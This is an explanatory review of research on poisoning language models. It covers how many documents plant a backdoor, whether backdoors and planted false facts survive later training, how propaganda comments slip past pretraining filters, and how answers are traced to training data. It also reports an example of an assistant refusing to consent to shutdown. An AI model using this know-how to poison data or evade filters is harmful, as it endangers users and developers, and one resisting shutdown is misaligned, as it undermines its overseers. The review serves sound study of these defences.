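| Model | Training tokens | Share of poisoned tokens | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not become clearly less effective. The percentage of data that is poisoned is therefore a poor guide to the risk from this attack.

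The result also held for a different behaviour. The team took a partly trained model from the open Pythia family, with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate mostly depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. With $n$ examples in total, of which $\beta$ are poisoned, a formula that fits the results is

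$$\text{attack success} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results, so it isn't safe to use this one for much larger datasets.

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's public service. Across the same hundredfold range of clean data, the language switch took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate by a factor of 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

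### Why might the number stay the same?

Larger models usually train on more data, which spreads the poisoned documents further apart. But larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that these effects might roughly cancel out.

Chang and colleagues' measurements of forgetting make this explanation plausible. With 250 poisoned documents spread evenly through the training data, one appeared about every 48 million tokens for the 600-million-weight model and about every billion for the 13-billion-weight model. Both gaps are far shorter than the 105 billion tokens projected for complete forgetting. The measurements showed a loss of about a quarter of the gain from a document for each tenfold increase in time. At that rate, the larger model would lose about a third of the gain because its gap is 22 times as long, but it could make up for this by learning more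 from each document. Nobody has tested this explanation on backdoors, and the forgetting rate comes from ordinary facts in one model.

Another possible reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to train the model to respond normally to the trigger. A false claim planted without a trigger is different, because clean text contains true statements that contradict it.

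The number of separate updates may also matter. When the team packed many poisoned examples into the same training batch, the Pythia model needed more of them in total. Each batch produces a single update to the model's weights, so the same number of poisoned examples produced fewer updates. The stage of pretraining made little difference. The model learned the German backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches from each of three starting points between a quarter of the way through pretraining and almost the end.

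### How far does the result reach?

The main experiment tested a nearly harmless behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a string that almost nobody types. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured until the model has been trained to refuse them, because a model that has only been pretrained often complies anyway.

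Gibberish may also be unusually easy to learn, because any nonsense counts as success. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly faulty software would have to work with code the attacker has never seen. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

The experiments also don't show what happens in the largest models, which have more than 13 billion weights and train on much more text per weight. Even the smaller Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 850 tokens per weight, compared with 20 in most of these runs and 40 at most. In that model, 250 poisoned documents would make up 0.000007% of the pretraining text, or one token in 14 million. The trend across the four sizes makes it conceivable that they could still plant a backdoor, but this would mean extending the result to a dataset over 20 times as large as any the team tested.

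The poisoned documents also went straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters and wouldn't know how many had survived.

### Do backdoors outlast further training?

Developers almost always train a model further after pretraining, and this sometimes removes a backdoor. Kandpal and colleagues found that 500 steps of fine-tuning on clean text were enough to remove theirs, whereas pretraining such models takes about 400,000 steps. The number of steps needed didn't depend on how long the attacker had trained the backdoor.

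The choice of clean text did matter. These are the results for the sentiment backdoor in the 2.7-billion-weight model:

| Further training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
| Published books | 6% | 87% |
| Web pages | 13% | 86% |
| Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |
| Original model, never backdoored | 6% | 83% |

Training on books reduced attack success to the level of the original model, but training on Wikipedia articles left more than a third of the attacks working and made the model worse at the task. These results are only for the 2.7-billion-weight model, so the more robust backdoors in the 6-billion-weight model might not disappear as quickly.

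Souly and colleagues also found that clean training weakened their backdoors. The language-switching backdoor in Pythia faded slowly during further pretraining, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed reduced attack success to nearly zero.

Training directly against the backdoor's behaviour worked much faster. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers, without the trigger, almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and about 100 such examples reduced attack success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not happen to train against its specific behaviour.

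Other findings on whether backdoors survive later training are mixed. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors planted during pretraining to make models output gibberish survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, while backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not. That same year, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had fine-tuned into versions of Claude survived safety training, especially in larger models.

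The strongest evidence that pretraining backdoors can last comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue one harmful command.

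They tested two kinds of trigger, a rare string and a kind of ordinary text that could appear in the agent's work. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts made after all the clean training produced the command.

| Model | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

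Counting the best of 32 attempts gives higher success rates than scoring a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, about 93% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 attempts. The figures therefore aren't comparable with success rates for single answers, though an attacker who can wait for many uses of the agent may need only one success.

Clean training did surprisingly little to remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-weight model with the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format it would use as an agent, which supervised fine-tuning then taught it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor. Ordinary tests might not have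 revealed it either, because the poisoned models did about as well on them as clean ones.

It isn't clear why these backdoors lasted when those in GPT-Neo disappeared after 500 steps. The GPT-Neo backdoors came from brief fine-tuning on a single prompt format, while these came from a large and varied set of documents spread throughout pretraining. The studies also used different kinds of data for the later training, so they don't isolate the cause.

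The amount of poison was also very large, since at 0.1% the attacker would have to supply about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the share for the 4-billion-weight model with the rare-string trigger, the rate fell from 20.0% in the comparable run to 0.8% at a share of 0.01%. At a share of 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. The rate was probably higher at the smaller of these two shares because each figure comes from a single run.

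Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably made models produce gibberish. Yet they barely worked for planting a backdoor that had to produce an exact command and survive three stages of clean training. Production models are far larger than 4 billion weights, and many go through midtraining on selected high-quality text, which this experiment left out. If the backdoor's effect keeps increasing with model size, a few thousand documents might have a stronger effect in those models, but nobody has published such a test.

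## How easily can poisoned data change a model's factual answers?

False statements in the training data can change a model's factual answers even when the prompt contains no trigger, and the model may still do well on standard tests. The number of false statements needed probably depends on how many true statements about the same fact are in the data, although experiments so far haven't tested this directly. The model's decisions don't always match its answers, since it can give the false answer without acting on it, or give the right answer and still make decisions that fit the false one.

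### Medical misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site PSNet, describes how Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects, according to the technology news site TechSpot. The researchers then gradually reduced the share of misinformation, and at 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Language models make some medical mistakes even without poisoning, so the poison probably doesn't account for all of these errors.

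The team estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The articles would average 500 tokens each and total 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. This estimate assumes that an attacker must poison the same share of a larger dataset, but Souly and colleagues found that this assumption is wrong for simple backdoors. Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the team's study for doctors, points out that it used only one training dataset.

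The poisoned models could still do well on common benchmarks, as *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes in its advice to health systems. A benchmark covers many facts, and an attack may change only a few of them. Even when a score falls, the cause can be hard to identify. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on false statements about capital cities, and its accuracy on 14,042 exam questions fell by 4.4 percentage points. But a matching model trained on true statements lost almost as much, so most of the drop came from the extra training rather than the false statements.

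As a defence, Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. If an answer includes a relationship that isn't in the graph, the system can flag it for review. This works without access to the training data, but it depends on the graph being complete and up to date. The system could mistake a recent discovery for an error, and it could miss a misleading answer if each relationship in it is correct.

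### Mixing true and false versions

A medical dataset contains an unknown number of true statements about each fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) controlled the mix of true and false statements during continued pretraining. They used four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and 52 well-established facts. Some of the training texts gave the true version of a fact, for example that hockey players hit a puck, and the rest gave a false version, for example that they hit a ball. The texts imitated news stories, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other kinds of writing.

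| False share of the training texts | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure above 55% for any share from 50% upwards, but the detailed results show this only at a share of 90%. The proportion of unclear answers usually stayed between 25% and 35%, so the models mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones instead of becoming less certain.

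When trained on equal numbers of true and false texts, the models still gave the true answer somewhat more often. The difference was surprisingly small, given that they had presumably seen the true answer many more times in pretraining. Recent training seems to affect a model's answers much more than earlier training, which would make continued pretraining an attractive target for poisoning.

Models' preferences, measured at checkpoints (copies saved during training), often stayed stable for a long time and then moved quickly towards the false answers. When all the texts were false, the change became visible after about 1,000 training steps. The paper gives this as 100,000 tokens, but the batch size it reports implies about a million, or 20,000 per fact. Some of the abruptness may come from the measurement, because a gradual change in probability looks sudden when the false answer overtakes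 the true one. Either way, a developer who tested the model shortly before the change could have found nothing wrong.

The poisoned network may still have contained the true answers. In the 3-billion-weight model, the preference for the false version appeared mainly in the last third of the layers. For the fastest land animal, the middle layers still ranked "cheetah" above "tiger", and the final layers reversed this. Copying a late-layer activation from a clean model into the poisoned one restored up to 56.8% of the lost answers. Nief and colleagues also found that late layers are important for recalling facts learned in fine-tuning.

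### Why a false claim may need more than a fixed number of documents

Clean text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, but it often contradicts a false claim. To see how much this could matter, suppose that the same question comes up $n_T$ times in the training data with the true answer and $n_F$ times with the false one. If the model gives the false answer probability $p$ and the true one $1-p$, the loss on these statements is

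$$L(p) = -n_F \log p \;-\; n_T \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{n_F}{n_F + n_T}$$

If 50 pages say the Tarn Institute is in Oslo and five say it is in Bergen, the best value of $p$ is 91%. If 50 pages say the capital of Sweden is Oslo and 50,000 say it is Stockholm, the best value is 0.1%. A dataset ten times as large might have 500,000 pages that give Stockholm as the capital, and the attacker would then need ten times as many false pages to get the same effect. If a trigger occurs only in the poisoned documents, $n_T$ is zero, so the best value is 100% however much clean text the developer adds.

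On this argument, a model's answer depends on the share of statements about that fact that are false, not on their share of the whole dataset. Changing an obscure fact would therefore take fewer false statements than changing a famous one. The calculation is a simplification, because real models don't reach the minimum for every fact and learn more from some documents than from others. They can also learn that one kind of website gives Oslo and another gives Bergen. The argument is therefore a hypothesis about real training that needs evidence.

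### Does the evidence fit?

Some of the best evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu's experiments on capital cities. They trained two small Qwen models on data containing 465 true statements for each country. When they added 500 false statements per country, making 52% of the total false, each model preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements, or 68%, both models always preferred it. The models began to prefer the false capital in most cases at about the point where false statements outnumbered true ones, even though both had already learned capitals such as Paris in pretraining.

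Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, also found that facts about rarely covered subjects were easier to corrupt than facts about dominant ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, even though all the facts followed the same training schedule. Qwen's pretraining data isn't public, so nobody outside the company can count how often each fact occurred in it. Common facts may also differ from specialised ones in other ways, such as having more plausible wrong answers. Still, the result is evidence against a simple rule that facts seen more often in pretraining are harder to change.

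In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new sentences favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentences with the names swapped. Models trained without the passages did so 52% to 55% of the time.

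The larger models trained on more text, so some pairs of runs had about the same number of poisoned tokens, but those tokens made up very different shares of the training data. The table compares these pairs. Each shift is the difference, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model, a tenth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million weights: +9.5 | 709 million weights: +11.1 |
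| About 560,000 | 150 million weights: +16.0 | 1.3 billion weights: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million weights: +18.6 | 709 million weights: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million weights: +20.1 | 1.3 billion weights: +18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, cutting the share of poisoned data to a tenth made little difference, which suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. Model size also differs within each pair, so faster learning in the larger models could have made up for the smaller share. The result may still fit the hypothesis, because the clean models' near-even scores suggest that ordinary web text contains little about whether Citroen is better than Renault. Almost nothing in the training data would then have contradicted the planted opinion, much as with a trigger.

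In most other experiments, the number and share of false statements rise together, so the results can't separate their effects. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, more false texts meant fewer true ones, while in the capitals experiment the number of true statements stayed the same. *PoisonBench*, a 2024 test of 22 models, found that the effect of an attack grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share, but it studied triggers in preference data. A direct test would keep the number of false statements fixed, vary the number of true ones, and repeat this for common and rare facts. Tian and Rizoiu's list of future work includes varying the number of true statements that remain.

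### From answers to decisions

A changed answer matters most if the model uses it in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game called *Guess the Capital*, which the training data don't mention. A board shows eight cities, including a country's real capital and the false one from the training data. A simple program sends the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program can recover from any single wrong answer.

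| Model, after 1,000 false statements per country | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game ends on the false capital | The same, after true training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 21.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

The game's rules explain part of the gap. Only four of the seven questions separate the real capital from the false one, and the model usually has to answer at least three of those four wrongly before the program picks the false capital. But even on a single such question, the poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the answer that fits the false capital only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models.

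The wording of the direct test probably matters too. The test compares two possible endings of a sentence about a country's capital, and that sentence is close to the training text. In the game, the model has to make true-or-false judgements about groups of cities. A model that has mostly memorised "The capital of France is Berlin" can pass the direct test without being able to use the claim in the game.

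Poisoned data can weaken a model's support for the right answer without changing the answer it gives. With 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-0.5B still scored the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases, but the gap had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log probability per token. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the outcome changed from the true capital to the false one.

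Retraining a poisoned Qwen model on the true capitals didn't always repair its decisions. In one version, where false statements had completely replaced the true ones, the corrected model preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A clean model with the same extra training reached 88.4%. The poisoned model rarely chose the false capital. It had become almost unable to answer the true-or-false questions, which is different from holding a lasting false belief. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected model scored 82.7%.

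### When the number is right and the story is wrong

Real misinformation often contains several claims. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually reported legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on data in which 100 passages from such posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. Afterwards, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the false number, 183, so a search for it would have missed the other eight.

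The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts led the model to learn the story. When passages used the phrase about arson arrests, the model falsely claimed arrests in 58% of its answers, even with the correct number, 24. It never made that claim after training on passages that gave 183 but described the people as charged. The experiment covers one story and one small model, but it shows why correcting a number may leave the misleading account in place.

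### False pages that a model only looks up

A chatbot can also repeat a false claim it has just found on the web. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers taken from misleading websites. Tian and Rizoiu treat this as a failure to select good sources. Removing those pages from the assistant's sources can fix such an answer, but it can't fix a falsehood stored in a model's weights.

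Turning off search is a simple way to check where a false answer came from. If the answer disappears, the model probably got it from a retrieved page. If it remains, it may come from the training data, or the model may have made it up, and finding out which requires tracing the answer back to particular documents.

Searching can hide a falsehood the model learned in training, but it can also introduce a new one. When Tian and Rizoiu put the correct legal categories in the prompt, none of 12 answers from the models trained on the arson posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. For medical systems that retrieve documents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers harmful instructions hidden in those documents a more pressing risk in many cases than poisoned training data.

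### Can filters keep propaganda out?

The people who posted the arson story were trying to reach people, and Tian and Rizoiu don't suggest that any deployed model trained on it. Graf and colleagues ask whether someone could use the methods of online propaganda, such as automated posting, to reach language models instead. They study public comment sections, where an attacker can add text to a page without owning the website.

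They estimated the chance that a comment would reach the training data by following pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through the filters used for Olmo 3. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The program that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed all the filters. Multiplying these gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

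or about 0.13% of attempts. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible for an automated system. But 250 was enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish, and a claim that contradicts thousands of honest pages might need far more. The team simulated the comments instead of posting them on real websites, so spam protection could make the true rate lower.

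The filters removed most of the pages, but pages with ordinary comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters weren't detecting the planted text. Filters of this kind check each page as a whole for signs of low quality, such as repetition or too few English words, so a fluent false claim can pass. Favouring reputable websites doesn't solve this, because a comment on a trusted site has the same web address as the article above it.

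Some poisoning attempts fail. Advertisements usually load after the rest of the page, so a crawler that saves only the original page misses their text. Developers also sometimes use a language model to rewrite web pages before training, and this removed the strings meant to make a model produce gibberish. But about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived, presumably because a good rewrite preserves a page's meaning.

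Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing saved copies of a page to find additions. These measures would also remove or downgrade useful discussions, such as readers' corrections to an article. They offer no protection when the website's owner publishes the false claim. Developers of models for languages with little text online face a further problem, because an attacker needs fewer pages to supply a large share of the available text.

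## Can an answer be traced to the training documents behind it?

Anyone with access to the training data can usually use a keyword search to find documents that state a given fact. Working out which documents led the model to its answer is much harder, and the documents that seem most influential often don't state the fact. One recent method finds almost all the planted examples in small fine-tuning datasets, but only after someone has seen the model misbehave. Several standard methods work less well when many documents teach the same thing.

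### Three meanings of "the document behind an answer"

Suppose a model says that the Tarn Institute is in Oslo, and a developer wants to find the document behind this answer. That could mean a document that states the claim, such as a planted page giving the institute's address, or one that shares wording with the answer, such as a museum's website with the phrase "is in the centre of Oslo, close to the harbour".

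A document "behind" an answer could also mean one whose removal from the training data would change the answer. A list of Norwegian research institutes, most of them in Oslo, might be such a document even if it doesn't mention the Tarn Institute, because it makes Oslo a likely guess. Removing a page that does state the claim might make no difference if fifty other pages state it too.

### Matching the wording

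*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for word-for-word matches between a model's response and its training data. It works with the open OLMo models, and for the largest it searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens. The tool uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so it can find the longest match for any part of the response without reading through the data.

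Most matches are common phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only the most unusual ones, about 23 for a 458-token response. It retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them with BM25, a keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words. This takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine without AI chips.

If OLMo says that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document with the same words and check where the document came from. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the response or even supports it.

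Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested *OLMoTrace* on code. When variables were renamed, *OLMoTrace* could still trace very short snippets but did much worse than a rival method on those longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match. A backdoor poses a different problem, because the trigger is in the prompt and the tool searches for matches to the response.

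### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Nobody can do this for billions of documents, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had more or less weight.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) starts from weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ training documents. At $\theta$, the gradient of the average loss (its slope with respect to each weight) is zero. Adding $\varepsilon$ times one document's loss to this average adds $\varepsilon g_{\text{doc}}$ to the gradient, where $g_{\text{doc}}$ is the gradient of that document's loss, so $\theta$ no longer minimises the new loss.

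Moving the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$ changes the slope by about $H\Delta\theta$. The curvature matrix $H$, also called the Hessian, describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction. At the new minimum, the two changes cancel out:

$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{doc}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\theta = -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g_{\text{doc}}$$

If $g_{\text{ans}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer, this move changes the answer's loss by about $g_{\text{ans}}^{\top}\Delta\theta$. Removing a document means setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$, which gives

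$$\text{change in the answer's loss} \approx \frac{1}{N}\; g_{\text{ans}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_{\text{doc}}$$

A positive result means that the answer would become less likely without the document, so the document supports it.

For a small example, imagine a model with one weight $\theta$, which is higher the more the model favours Bergen over Oslo. It has two training documents. The loss on the Bergen document is $(\theta-1)^2$ and the loss on the Oslo document is $(\theta+1)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where its curvature is 2 and the two gradients are −2 and 2. Let the loss on the answer "Bergen" be $(\theta-2)^2$, which is 4 at this point and has a gradient of −4. The estimates are:

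$$\text{remove the Bergen document: } \tfrac{1}{2}\times(-4)\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-2) = 2$$

$$\text{remove the Oslo document: } \tfrac{1}{2}\times(-4)\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 = -2$$

Retraining would actually change the loss by 5 and −3. The estimates have the right signs but are too small, because removing half the data is a large change. If the Bergen document's weight in the training loss were cut by only a tenth, the estimate would be 0.20 and the true change 0.21. Curvature measures how firmly the rest of the data holds the model's weight in place, so if it were 20 instead of 2, each estimate would be a tenth as large.

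Real language models don't meet the assumptions behind this derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate how the finished model would change if it trained a little more on a document, with a penalty for moving its weights or outputs far from their current values. They tested how accurately their method estimates this change, but not how well the estimate reflects the document's effect during the original training.

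### Making the calculation feasible

For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues avoided computing this matrix in full by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and describes the curvature within each layer mainly through two much smaller matrices. A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have 16.8 million rows, while the two smaller matrices have about 4,096 rows each.

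The team also left out the attention weights and searched only part of the pretraining data. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out the attention weights lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 on a model with about 1.6 million weights.

Even with such shortcuts, comparing one answer with every training document takes about as much computation as pretraining, because it requires a gradient for each document. Researchers can spread this computation across many questions by processing them together, or they can compress the gradients and store them. *Influcoder* (2026) instead trains a separate text encoder to reproduce the rankings.

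In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation by training the model slightly towards and away from a generated answer, then measuring which training documents become easier or harder to predict. For a very small update, the change in a document's loss depends on $g_{\text{doc}}^{\top} g_{\text{ans}}$, which is the influence formula without the curvature term.

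### More abstract influences in larger models

Grosse and colleagues applied their method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to "continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" or "existing" with the assistant's reply, but were about subjects like Anglican churches after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

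Influence was usually spread over many passages, so typical answers don't seem to come from a handful of memorised documents. A passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer, as we would expect from the reversal curse. The search covered only part of the training data, though, and may have missed more influential passages.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

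In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the whole pretraining dataset of a model with 8 billion weights. (A different team measured forgetting.) Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and scales it to a standard length, so that passages with large gradients don't dominate the results. The index of all 365 million C4 passages takes up 87 terabytes.

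For 5,415 facts, the team compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that searches by meaning. They checked whether each method's top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one step on each passage separately and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

| Search method | A top-ten passage states the fact | Average change in the answer's probability |
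|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had over twice as much effect on the answer. This effect was measured by training the finished model on a passage for one more step, and it may differ from the passage's effect during pretraining. If the model has already learned a fact well, another statement of it adds little.

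Many influential passages seem to help the model guess the answer. When it correctly completed a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", the most influential passage was about an American professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from the name. Other results were noise, such as a page about a gaming podcast for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

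As models grew and trained for longer, the passages that influenced their answers were more likely to state the fact. A better model may rely less on guessing from names and more on text about the fact.

### Facts and calculations

A planted fact may be easier to trace than a planted way of reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers to factual and mathematical questions. They then looked for each answer in the 500 documents that most influenced it.

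| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The larger model probably scored lower on factual questions because its questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, influential documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. Documents with a formula or code for finding the slope of a line were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type.

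The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may not have included documents with the answers to the reasoning questions. But the team did find some of the intermediate answers in the sample, and the documents containing them had little influence. This supports the idea that the models had learned a procedure rather than memorised the solutions.

### Do the estimates agree with retraining?

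Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the text that supports particular facts. For one pair of models, they used Wikipedia and removed every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one entity, unless that entity was very common.

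The second model got 261 facts wrong that the first had got right. Its overall accuracy was only 3.2 percentage points lower than the first model's 20.5%, partly because it got some other facts right that the first had missed. Without Warsaw in its training data, for example, it was less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of another country.

The team then checked whether influence functions could find the sentences behind those 261 facts. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities. With K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one. Some of those sentences may still have been relevant, because a sentence about Warsaw alone can make the model more likely to name Warsaw. The retraining can't show how much these sentences mattered, since the team removed both kinds of sentence together.

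Similar wording is also a poor guide to a document's effect. *STRIDE* (2026) compared attribution scores with results from training on 256 subsets of the pretraining data. For models with 1.38 billion weights, scores based on shared words correlated at only 0.09 with the measured effects.

Influence functions have done better in fine-tuning experiments. Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and repeated the fine-tuning. The model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

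Such checks take a lot of computation even for small experiments. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). Chang and colleagues did not try retraining their 8-billion-weight model, because pretraining a model of that size even once requires so much computation.

### Finding planted examples

Poisoned fine-tuning data makes a good test of tracing, because researchers know which examples they planted. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on ordinary instructions mixed with far fewer poisoned examples. Some poisoned sets taught the models to give harmful answers, and others planted a backdoor that worked over 99% of the time.

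The RepT method compares examples using activations instead of gradients for the weights. For each example, it records the activations at the last token of the prompt and the direction in which changing the activations at the start of the response would make that response more likely. It then searches for training examples that resemble the model's bad answer in both respects. The table gives the share of the top 100 results that were poisoned, across the three models.

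| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classic influence function | 6–23% | 3–5% |
| LESS, another gradient method | 43–56% | 5–10% |
| RepT | 98–100% | 100% |

The backdoor result is impressive, but the search started from prompts that already contained the trigger. A developer who has never seen the backdoor activate has no bad answer to trace. The trigger may also make the poisoned examples easier to find, because it is a distinctive feature they share with the test prompt. Documents that state a planted fact in many different wordings might be harder to find this way.

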